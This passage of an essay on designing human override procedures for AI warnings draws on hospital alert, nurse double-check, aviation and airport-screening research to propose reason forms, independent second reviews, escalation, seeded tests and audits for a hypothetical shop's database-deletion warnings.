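These empty reasons don't mean the decisions were bad. Pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overrides and judged 79% appropriate. The hospitals' system displayed more than three alerts for every drug physicians ordered for inpatients, and hardly anyone would write a considered sentence for each one.

Other reasons are specific but turn out to be untrue. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked patients' charts after overrides by the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode interaction alerts most often. As noted earlier, they found that only 36% of those who promised to monitor a patient did so, even though prescribers could order the follow-up test as they dismissed the alert. Of 35 overrides with a promise to adjust the dose, 21 led to an adjustment. When prescribers wrote that the patient had already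 tolerated both drugs, the chart supported this in 63 of 78 cases. In this sample, claims about the past were more reliable than promises, perhaps because many prescribers meant to keep their promises and forgot.

The prescribers chose "other" 98 times but explained it only 18 times. In six of those explanations, they wrote that another clinician had recommended the drug. But the researchers found a possible reason in the charts for 70 of the 80 unexplained overrides, so the prescribers may have had a reason for most of them and not bothered to type it.

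The shop's form should ask for a fact the AI didn't have and where to check it, such as "Billing moved to the new database on Monday; see its connection log." The menu shouldn't offer "reviewed" or "approved" as reasons. If the reason is a promise, such as "I'll take a backup first", the system should hold the deletion until the backup exists. Staff also need a simple way to report an AI mistake, since that is the only reason for many good overrides.

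A form like this takes a minute or two, so it suits a few warnings a week but would fail with dozens a day. Even at the lower rate, people will start pasting in old reasons once they realise nobody reads them.

### A second person

The best evidence on second reviewers comes from nurses, who in many hospitals must check drugs in pairs. A children's hospital in Sydney required two nurses to check most drugs independently, without telling each other what to expect. Observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses covered by this rule. A second nurse checked more than 90% of the doses, but only 36 of the checks were independent. In the rest, one nurse gave the other details such as the name of the drug, which researchers call priming. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one, where an error was any departure from the prescription or procedure.

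A little arithmetic shows why a primed check adds so little. In the last section, an independent colleague who approved only 30% of the dangerous commands that a pressured engineer released cut wrong overrides from 40% to 12%. Now suppose the colleague sees the engineer's approval first and simply goes along with it nine times out of ten. The colleague then approves

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.3) = 93%

of those dangerous commands, and the pair lets 37% through instead of 40%. The company pays for two people's time and gets barely more protection than one person gives. The log also has two names on it, so the decision looks safer than it is.

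Double-checks become formalities partly because the first person is usually right. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, called the second check "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for a familiar dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior's work, and that each checker may leave the responsibility to the other. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted hazards, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check.

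It is less clear whether independent checks work, because nurses so seldom do them. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found three good studies, only one of which linked double-checking to fewer errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use such checks judiciously. Some evidence supports that view. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of hospital errors, found that those that had gone through a double-check were less likely to be harmful. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check found planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 assigned to single-check.

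In the Sydney observations, the second check was optional for some low-risk drugs. Nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses when they chose to do one and 37 when they didn't. Newer nurses were more likely to ask for one. The two groups of doses may have differed in other ways, but people probably check more carefully when someone is unsure and wants help. This fits Rank and Jacobson's experiment, in which nurses who could consult colleagues mostly refused to give the overdose. The shop should make it easy for an engineer to ask for a second opinion on any warning, and require one only for the most serious warnings.

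When the procedure requires a second person's check, that person should get the original warning and the facts, ideally including some that the engineer didn't use, and should answer before seeing what anyone else thinks. In Sydney, each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which is a manageable amount of time for a few deletions a month.

A check isn't necessarily a formality just because the second person nearly always agrees. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes two common alerts that prescribers and reviewing pharmacists each overrode more than 90% of the time. Most of these overrides were justified because the alerts didn't apply to the patient.

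### Whether to wait

A delay gives people time to find facts and gets them away from whoever is hurrying them. Hofling's nurses had neither advantage.

A delay is worth its cost when

*p* × (*m*₀ − *m*₁) × *H* > *D*.

As before, *p* is the share of warnings that are true and *H* is the harm, measured in needless stops. *m*₀ is the share of true warnings that people wrongly override without the delay, and *m*₁ is the share with it. *D* is the loss from waiting.

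Suppose that 20% of warnings are true and that waiting a day cuts the share of true warnings that are wrongly overridden from 40% to 10%. For data with no current backup, where the harm is 92, waiting prevents an average of 0.2 × 0.3 × 92, or about 5.5 units of harm per warning. The shop should wait unless a day's delay is more than about 5.5 times as bad as a needless stop. For data with a tested backup, where the harm is 2, waiting prevents only 0.12 units, so it makes sense only if the delay does almost no harm. The drop from 40% to 10% is a guess, and the shop would have to measure its own.

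In a hospital, *D* can be very large, as the Pennsylvania warfarin trial showed. In an office, the greater danger is that staff make the delay meaningless. They may request deletions a week early, before thinking about them, so that the waiting period is over when they need it, or they may mark every job as urgent. The delay is also wasted unless someone is assigned to investigate before it ends.

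### Where an objection goes next

An engineer who objects and is told again to go ahead needs another way to raise the objection. *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation*, a survey of clinic staff, found that the most common barrier to speaking up was the belief that it wouldn't work, which 38% reported, while 25% cited the unpredictable reaction of the person causing the concern. Nurses and therapists reported both barriers more often than physicians did. To address these barriers, an override procedure needs a route by which an objection can change the outcome, along with protection for the person who objects.

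A formal channel can be too slow. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* cites a review in which East Asian nurses in strongly hierarchical hospitals preferred formal reporting systems to direct communication, and notes that this can delay urgent messages. The shop could delete a database before anyone reads a formal report, so the job should stay on hold while the objection is open, and the next person to review it should have a deadline.

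The system can also escalate every disagreement automatically, because deciding to go over someone's head is the hardest part. If the engineer has recorded "hold" and the duty manager wants to release the job, the software can send both notes to the operations director. The engineer then doesn't have to choose to escalate, and the duty manager has less reason to take it personally.

People also watch what happens to those who object, as Smolensk and OceanGate suggest. In *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016), anaesthesiologists listed expected repercussions among the main obstacles to speaking up, and said that being certain about the consequences helped.

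The shop could give its staff some of that certainty with a written rule that nobody loses pay, a bonus or an assignment because of a hold made in good faith, even if the hold proves needless. It could also require someone outside the engineering department to approve any disciplinary action against a person within six months of their raising an objection. Such a rule is better at preventing dismissals than quieter punishments, such as being given duller projects.

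Strong protection could let a stubborn employee hold up one job after another. A short deadline for the director's decision limits these delays. But if the director always sides with whoever wants to release the job, staff will conclude that objecting is pointless and stop doing it.

### Training people to speak up

In crew resource management, airlines teach crews to share information and question one another. Hospitals use similar techniques. In graded assertiveness, a person starts with a hint or question, then states a concern, then proposes a different action, and finally tells the other person to stop. The copilot at Überlingen only repeated what the display showed and never got past the first step. Under the two-challenge rule, a person raises a concern twice and, if the answer is still unsatisfactory, goes to someone else or acts.

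The main trials of such training took place in hospitals, and their results depend heavily on whether the researchers measured what people felt or what they did. O'Donovan and McAuliffe (*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, 2020) reviewed 14 attempts to help health workers speak up and found mixed results. Their review included studies led by Pian-Smith, Thomas and O'Connor, and the anaesthesiologists' trial, which tested a 50-minute workshop. Two further experiments concern hygiene. Schmutz, Grande and Sax (in *Selected Abstracts from the 27th Annual Meeting of the Society in Europe*, 2022) had an actor playing a doctor break minor hygiene rules in front of 20 two-person teams. Stutz and colleagues, whose trial appears in *Influences of Infection Prevention and Control Practices for Transmissible Infections*, compared simulation training with a video.

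| Training | What people felt or intended | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Two-challenge rule for anaesthesia trainees (Pian-Smith) | – | Challenged other physicians more often and more effectively in simulations |
| Workshop for 71 qualified anaesthesiologists | – | No significant difference in any of three simulated events |
| Team training (Thomas) | – | Asked more questions, shared more information and were more assertive in a simulated resuscitation |
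| Videos of senior doctors' experiences (O'Connor) | Mixed results, with more positive attitudes in one comparison | No significant improvement |
| Short speaking-up exercise (Schmutz and colleagues) | Confidence high from the start, and unchanged | 13% more speaking up than in the control group |
| Simulation compared with video (Stutz) | More willing to speak up after simulation, but no safer doing so | – |

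In an experiment by Schmutz and colleagues, participants rated their confidence that they would speak up at 5.5 out of 7 before the training, but none of them spoke up when the actor broke the rules. The training then changed their behaviour without changing their confidence. A company that surveyed only its staff's confidence before and after such a course would have missed both the problem and the improvement. The groups were small, and the researchers did not follow them up later.

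The conflict between the two trials with anaesthesiologists is harder to explain. Pian-Smith's participants were trainees who knew what to look for, because the researchers had told them they would have opportunities to practise speaking up. The workshop trial was randomised, which is the stronger design, and its participants were established specialists. Only a quarter of them spoke up to a fellow anaesthesiologist. On this evidence, training can teach people how to object, but a company shouldn't rely on it to make them object when safety is at stake.

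Training people to speak up also puts the burden on those with the least power. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, a study of obstetricians who lead teams, criticises earlier research for focusing on training juniors to be braver and neglecting how leaders keep people quiet. It might be cheaper to train one head of engineering to ask "What did the warning find?" than to train thirty engineers to challenge the head. Sharing information routinely may help too. In *Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up*, most groups of operating-room staff found it easier to speak up after surgeons' teams introduced structured briefings, although this finding is again about how staff felt, not what they did.

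### What the warning should show

An engineer needs something specific to point to when contradicting a calm and confident superior. Uncertainty about the issue was another of the main obstacles in the anaesthesiologists' trial, and a label such as "high risk" does not reduce that uncertainty.

*Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that an expert panel chose five things to consider before creating an alert for a drug interaction: the interaction's severity, its probability, what it means for treatment, the patient's characteristics and the strength of the evidence. These are also a good list of what the recipient of a warning needs to know. In the database example, they are what the shop could lose, how likely that is, what to do, what is unusual about this database and what evidence the AI has.

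The override procedure should state the potential harm prominently. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, cancer doctors and nurses read about colleagues' errors, and the potential harm strongly predicted whether they thought they would speak up. The discomfort they expected to feel had almost as large an effect, so if the harm is described vaguely, people could easily stay silent to avoid an awkward conversation.

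The procedure should show the engineer the AI's past accuracy as the share of similar warnings that were true, because the detector's overall accuracy would be badly misleading. A low share might encourage people to dismiss the warning, but staff who deal with the false alarms will notice them anyway. Explaining how the AI tends to go wrong also helps. When Faas and colleagues asked people to oversee an AI that marked tests, many checked every answer and found this frustrating. They preferred to look for errors where they knew the AI was weak.

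Finally, the warning should include the question that would settle the matter. For the database, it might read:

> This job will permanently delete the old customer database. A billing program read from it 40 minutes ago. The newest backup is five weeks old, so we could not recover anything added since. Of the last 25 warnings like this, 11 were true. Most of the others involved forgotten test scripts. Does billing still use this database?

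A reply of "That's fine, go ahead" doesn't answer that question, and the engineer can say so without challenging the head's judgement. The head should see the same screen as the engineer, because a one-line paraphrase in the team chat would probably leave out the backup.

An informative warning helps only if people read it. The alerts in Slight and colleagues' study already named the interaction and often suggested what to do, yet almost a third of the overrides they examined were inappropriate. Each warning should begin with the facts that change from one warning to the next, since people soon stop reading text that is always the same.

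### The deletion with ten seconds to decide

Suppose the shop's storage is about to fill up, which will stop customers from paying. The engineer starts the clean-up job to free space, and the database warning appears with ten seconds left. The engineer can't consult a colleague or write down a reason in that time, so the shop needs to make most of the decisions beforehand.

The screen shows only the billing read and the age of the backup. Because there is no current backup, it doesn't offer permanent deletion. The engineer can keep the job on hold or free enough space for an hour by clearing temporary files. If the engineer does nothing, the job stays on hold. If the database had a tested backup, the screen would also show a "delete" button, which the engineer could press without asking anyone.

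Even if the head of engineering types "just delete it" in the chat, that message can't release the job, so the engineer has nothing to gain by giving in. Habit is also less dangerous, because a careless click can't destroy the data. Within the hour, before anyone discusses the outcome, the engineer writes down what they knew and why they made their decision. The duty manager reads the note the next day.

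If there are no temporary files to clear, the payment page fails for a few minutes. The shop accepts this because it can recover more easily from a short outage than from losing five weeks of records. A hospital or power company might find an outage harder to recover from than lost records, in which case it should choose the opposite default, also in advance.

### The deletion with a day to decide

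Now suppose the old database sits on a rented server. The contract renews at noon tomorrow, so a needless hold would cost another month's rent. There is no time for a fresh backup, because a full copy would take three days. The engineer starts the job at ten in the morning, and the warning appears.

1. The system holds the job. The engineer reads the warning and records "hold" or "release", along with a fact that would change their mind. Only then can the engineer forward the warning or ask for approval.
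2. The system asks the billing team whether any live program uses the database, and gives them until one o'clock to answer. Billing supplies the fact and has no vote.
3. The head of engineering can add a fact and a place to check it. The form has no field for approval.
4. The duty manager, who doesn't report to the head, receives the warning and the facts without anyone's opinion, checks at least one of the facts and records a decision by three o'clock.
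5. The system then shows everyone both judgements. If the engineer and the duty manager disagree, it sends their notes to the operations director, who has until five. The job stays on hold if the director doesn't answer.
6. If the decision is to release the job, the system switches the database off overnight without deleting it. If a billing program fails, someone switches the database back on and the deletion is cancelled.
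7. If nothing has failed by eleven the next morning, the system deletes the database.

The overnight test matters because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But it can miss a program that runs once a month, so billing also has to check its schedule.

The figures from the last section give a rough estimate of the benefit of requiring two independent judgements. For 20 warnings about data with no current backup, letting an engineer decide alone lost about 22 units, even without pressure from the head. That engineer released 90% of harmless jobs and 10% of dangerous ones. If the duty manager independently approves 90% of the harmless jobs that the engineer would release and 30% of the dangerous ones, together they release 81% of all harmless jobs and 3% of all dangerous ones. The right to override then gains about 2 units, before counting anyone's time or the effect of the overnight test.

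That is barely worth having, and it depends on the two people making different mistakes. If the shop could copy the database in time, the harm would fall from 92 to 2, letting the engineer decide alone would gain nearly 14 units, and most of this procedure would be unnecessary.

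## Testing and auditing the arrangement

Nearly all the response rates used for the shop so far are guesses, including the 3% of dangerous jobs that the engineer and the duty manager would release together. The shop can replace these guesses with measurements. The override rate is the easiest to collect, but it is little help in judging whether people override the right warnings.

### Two companies with the same override rate

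Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 warnings in a year and override 900 of them.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 95 | 300 |
| True warnings set aside | 5 (5%) | 230 (77%) |
| False alarms | 905 | 700 |
| False alarms obeyed | 10 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Overrides that were right | 895 of 900 (99%) | 670 of 900 (74%) |

Staff at the first company judge warnings very well, and their main problem is a detector that raises too many false alarms. Staff at the second company let through three-quarters of the real dangers, but a manager who checked ten random overrides there would probably find that seven or eight were right, and might not worry.

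### What to measure

An auditor needs both the share of true warnings that people overrule and the share of false alarms that they obey. Either figure alone is easy to game; for example, people who obey every warning never overrule a true one.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing its output. But the two rates can match by accident. At the shop's strict setting, 56% of warnings are false, so an engineer who overrode a random 56% would pass this comparison while dismissing more than half of the true warnings.

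The auditor should split both measures by who was present and who decided. Suppose engineers overrule 10% of true warnings when alone and 40% when the head of engineering has told them to go ahead. If the head does this for a third of true warnings, the overall rate is 20%, which doesn't show the head's influence. Ordinary logs can also be misleading, because the head may comment mostly on urgent jobs, which engineers might have released anyway.

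Responses also change over time. CASRA's *Newsletter 19* (2018), from a Swiss research centre for security, describes a study of airport X-ray screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when they were busy. Testers in Anthropic's trial also caught fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on. An auditor should therefore compare responses to warnings early and late in a shift, and compare each month's responses with those from the system's first weeks.

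People's confidence is a poor substitute for these measures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code either was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident. Some had run only generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect, yet a company that counted checks or minutes of review would have given them credit.

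A low number of objections isn't reassuring. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or because they fear the consequences.

### Planting warnings

In a seeded test, someone plants a warning or danger with a known correct response and records what people do. Airports do this routinely. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) describes software that adds images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Houston laboratory where quality staff submit invented cases that look like ordinary police work.

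The shop could run its own test as follows.

1. Someone outside engineering writes the planted warnings, both true and false, and records the right answer to each in advance. In Houston, this is the job of a quality division that reports directly to senior management.
2. The company tells staff that it will plant warnings during the year, what it will record and who will see the results, but not when the tests will happen. Anyone can decline to take part. The head of engineering has to agree separately, because some tests will use the head's name to give false reassurance.
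3. The planted job points to a dummy database, and the command can't delete anything even if the engineer approves it. One person on call knows about every test and can stop it. Nobody runs tests during a real outage.
4. A computer decides at random which warnings come with a message from the head saying "That's fine, go ahead."
5. The system records the engineer's decision, which facts they opened, how long they took and who else was in the chat.
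6. Soon afterwards, someone tells the engineer that it was a test, explains the right answer and asks whether they had suspected.

After an airport screener spots a planted image, the software removes the image and the screener has to check the bag again, because it may also contain a real weapon. The shop needs a similar rule so that nobody ignores a real warning that arrives during a test.

Telling staff about the programme probably makes them more careful, so the results will look a little too good. Announcing individual tests would inflate the results more. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors, both false positives and false negatives, on disguised samples than on samples they knew were tests. Keeping the programme secret would avoid this problem but could do lasting damage to trust, especially when a test includes a false message from a staff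 member's boss.

The shop shouldn't use the results to rank or punish engineers, because no engineer will see enough planted warnings to get a reliable individual score. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, it took about 100 planted images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when scores have consequences for individuals, and reaching that took 159 to 324 images, depending on the half-year.

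### When staff recognise the test

Houston's analysts completed 901 planted cases by the end of 2018 and identified 51 of them as tests. The clues included fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold one, and handwriting on forms that was too neat for a police officer, which led the quality staff to start writing with their other hand. One firearms examiner correctly guessed that a gun was part of a test because it "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

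The laboratory gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and fines them a dollar for a wrong guess. Their explanations of how they spotted it help the quality staff make better tests, but Hundl and colleagues say the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. An engineer who is looking for tests may read every warning more closely than usual. At the shop, a test that named a database nobody had heard of would be easy to spot.

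Planted dangers can be too easy to detect even when nobody recognises them as planted. Buser and colleagues found that screeners detected planted images more often than real prohibited items carried by undercover testers, of which they detected 79%. Screeners who did better on the planted images also did better on the real items, so the images were useful for comparing screeners, but detection rates on them overstated how many real items screeners would catch.

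Automated checks can have the same problem. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. It withheld every planted error of four kinds and 70–90% of the other kinds, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI produced by itself. The shop should therefore expect people to miss a larger share of real dangers than of planted ones, and report results for both where it can.

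Repeating the same tests can also make familiarity look like improvement. The airport's average detection rate rose over four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. They recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average approaches 90%. The shop will need new warnings each year for the same reason.

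### A worked example

Suppose the shop plants 120 true warnings. Engineers see 60 with no comment from anyone senior and dismiss 12 of them, or 20%. They see the other 60 with the head's assurance and dismiss 24, or 40%. The difference is 20 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures the uncertainty due to chance, is

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 60 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 60) = 0.082, or 8.2 points.

The 95% confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from about 4 to 36 points. The assurance almost certainly makes engineers dismiss more true warnings, but the effect could be small or very large.

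Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many warnings. The shop would need about 154 in each group to estimate the difference to within 10 percentage points either way, and about 615 to get within 5. If the assurance really raised dismissals from 20% to 30%, the shop would need about 290 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The shop may not need that much precision to decide. In the earlier break-even example, the right to override was worthwhile only if people dismissed no more than 18% of true warnings. With the head's assurance, the 95% interval for the dismissal rate runs from about 28% to 52%, so the right clearly isn't worthwhile at those costs. Without the assurance, the interval runs from about 10% to 30%, so the shop can't yet tell whether the right is worthwhile.

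Getting even 120 responses is hard for a company with 18 real warnings a month. Houston aims for planted cases to equal about 5% of its normal work, and at that rate the company would need 11 years. If it planted ten true warnings a month, it would need one year, but the share of warnings that are true would rise from 44% to 64%, and engineers would probably start taking warnings more seriously. Airports want this effect because people tend to overlook things they rarely see, but it would distort the company's measurements.

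A practice session is quicker but less realistic. If 30 engineers each handle four true warnings and five false ones in an afternoon, the shop gets 120 responses to true warnings and keeps the usual mix of true and false warnings. But the shop learns less about engineers in general from four responses by one person than from one response each by four people. The interval above assumes that all 120 responses are independent, so an analyst would have to adjust it.

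This test measures how often engineers follow a wrong assurance, but not how often the head gives one. The shop should also send planted warnings to the head and record whether the head opens them before replying.

### Reviewing past overrides

Planted warnings cover only the situations that someone thought to invent. A review of past overrides covers real situations, but the reviewers have to work out what the right decision was.

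Reviewers should see only what was available to the person who decided. They are likely to judge the override more harshly if they know that the company later lost its records, and may be more lenient if they know that the head of engineering made the decision. Someone other than the reviewers should remove the outcome, names and job titles from each file, along with any chat remarks that reveal them, such as "the boss is happy with this".

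The reviewers should judge the warning and the override separately. Alsaidan and colleagues did this with hospital drug alerts, because a doctor can be right to override an alert for a particular patient even when the alert correctly follows its rules. Two researchers assessed each case independently, and a pharmacist settled any disagreement they couldn't resolve.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, sampled 200 overrides by the prescribers who overrode alerts most often and 100 by the rest. Reviewers knew that some cases might come from frequent overriders, but they did not know any prescriber's override rate. Sampling this way finds more of the worrying cases, but the auditor must weight the two groups properly before estimating an overall rate.

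The auditor also has to decide what counts as an override. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* identifies overrides by what doctors ordered, not by which button they pressed. For example, an interaction alert counts as overridden if the doctor ordered both drugs. Similarly, if an engineer at the shop cancels a job and then runs it from another terminal, that should count as an override.

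Reviewers' raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers each approve 90 of 100 overrides and agree on 90 cases. If they had approved 90% at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 0.44 is much less impressive than 90% agreement sounds.

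Reviewers can also agree because they share the same mistaken standard. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, reviewers agreed very closely (kappa 0.79 to 0.97). Yet the share of drug interaction overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, probably in part because the teams used different criteria. The shop could ask someone from another company to review a few of the same cases using their own criteria.

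Warnings that people heeded are harder to judge, because an engineer who cancels a deletion doesn't find out whether billing would have failed, and a doctor who changes a prescription doesn't find out whether the patient would have bled. Auditors often leave these cases out, but then they can't estimate how many false alarms people obey. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, the source of the emergency department figures given earlier, reviewed 182 heeded alerts alongside 200 overridden ones. It covered only drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher across the whole system.

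The shop can keep the old database after a cancelled deletion and watch whether any program uses it over the next month. If none does, the warning was probably false. If one does, someone still has to check whether that program needed the data. Where such a check isn't possible, planted false alarms are a better way to measure how often people obey warnings needlessly.

### How airlines monitor responses

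Airlines already use flight data monitoring to check how pilots respond to automated warnings. After each flight, the airline downloads data from the aircraft's recorder and looks for departures from normal procedure. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) explains how to apply this monitoring to TCAS instructions, which are rare enough for the airline to examine every one.

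Software finds the TCAS instruction in the data, and an analyst checks whether the crew reported it. The analyst then compares the aircraft's movement with the required response and decides whether to follow up. If so, a safety manager goes through an animation of the flight with both pilots, ideally with a training captain present. The guidance describes this review as a learning opportunity, and the airline can add simulator practice.

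If the crew didn't file a report, their identity usually stays protected. Only a designated "gatekeeper" can contact them. The gatekeeper asks them to file a report and handles the discussion if they remain anonymous. The airline can therefore learn from a mistake that nobody admitted, without giving managers the names of people to punish.

The airline also counts instructions by type, altitude, aircraft and duration, which can reveal problems unrelated to disobedience. A rise in "level off" instructions, for example, may mean that pilots are approaching their assigned altitude too fast. Slowing the climb would prevent many of those warnings. At the shop, a rise in deletion warnings might likewise mean that one team isn't labeling its test databases.

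A 2016 incident near Sudbury, Canada, described by IATA and EUROCONTROL, shows why the records should be automatic. Two aircraft passed 0.4 nautical miles apart at the same height after one captain manoeuvred against a TCAS instruction. The pilots didn't report their responses, so air traffic staff didn't realise how serious the incident was or contact investigators immediately. By the time anyone tried to secure the cockpit voice recordings, the recorders had overwritten them. The shop should automatically save the warning, the chat and the decision whenever a warning appears.

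The shop can copy the complete records, the gatekeeper and the blame-free discussions, but not the scoring. Pilots must nearly always follow TCAS, so an analyst can usually tell from the data whether they did the right thing. An engineer is sometimes right to override a warning, so the shop also needs human reviewers to judge the overrides.

### Testing legal requirements for oversight

Companies with high-risk AI systems will have to show that they meet the AI Act's requirement for effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts two ways to check this. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether overseers are trained. Or the auditor can watch overseers at work and measure whether they notice bad outputs and correctly override them.

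Checklists take little effort, but the shop could easily pass one. Its engineers have a button to stop the job, know that the AI makes mistakes and are formally free to refuse. Yet in the seeded test, they dismissed 40% of true warnings when the head told them to go ahead.

Measuring performance takes experts and time, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It's also unclear how often a company should repeat the test after updating the AI or changing staff. The paper suggests combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer. That wouldn't catch the shop's problem, because its checklist gives a clear but wrong answer. It seems better to require at least a small seeded test wherever a wrong override could cause serious harm.

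Recent proposals differ in how much they test beyond documentation. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches legal duties to specific checks, such as whether users can switch AI functions off and whether the system records its decisions. These checks are necessary, but they show only that people could intervene. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for tests of whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently, and whether their decisions have changed outcomes. It calls arrangements that only look like control "fictional human oversight".

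Documenting an oversight arrangement can expose problems before anyone tests it. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for recording who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, the template revealed that two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other.

Testing cannot establish how safe is safe enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that there is no ground truth for this, which makes it hard to set a legal threshold for effective oversight. A regulator could at least require companies to choose their own limits, justify them and publish them before testing. Otherwise a company can look at its results and then decide they are good enough.

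### Acting on the results

The shop should also decide in advance which results will lead to which changes.

| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| Most warnings are false, and engineers dismiss more true ones as a shift goes on, whoever is present | Raise the threshold or remove the least accurate kinds of warning |
| Engineers judge well alone but dismiss many true warnings after a senior person's assurance | Take the decision away from that person and record the engineer's judgement first |
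| The second reviewer approves nearly all planted dangers that the first approved | Hide the first person's answer and give the second person more time |
| Engineers obey false alarms even when the facts on screen contradict them | Make those facts clearer, and practise with false alarms as well as true ones |
| Reviewers often find that an override was right for the same reason | Correct the detector so that it stops raising that false alarm |
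| People still set aside more true warnings than the break-even rate after a change of procedure | Withdraw the right to override that kind of warning |

In the worked example, engineers dismissed twice as many true warnings when the head reassured them, so the shop should change the procedure and test it again rather than raise the threshold. Until the new results are in, it should suspend engineers' right to override warnings about data with no current backup, because another wrong decision could cause permanent loss. Engineers can still override warnings about data with a tested backup.

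If the shop permanently withdraws the right to override those warnings, it should keep planting false alarms and counting the harmless jobs it blocks. A better detector or faster backups could later make the right worth restoring.
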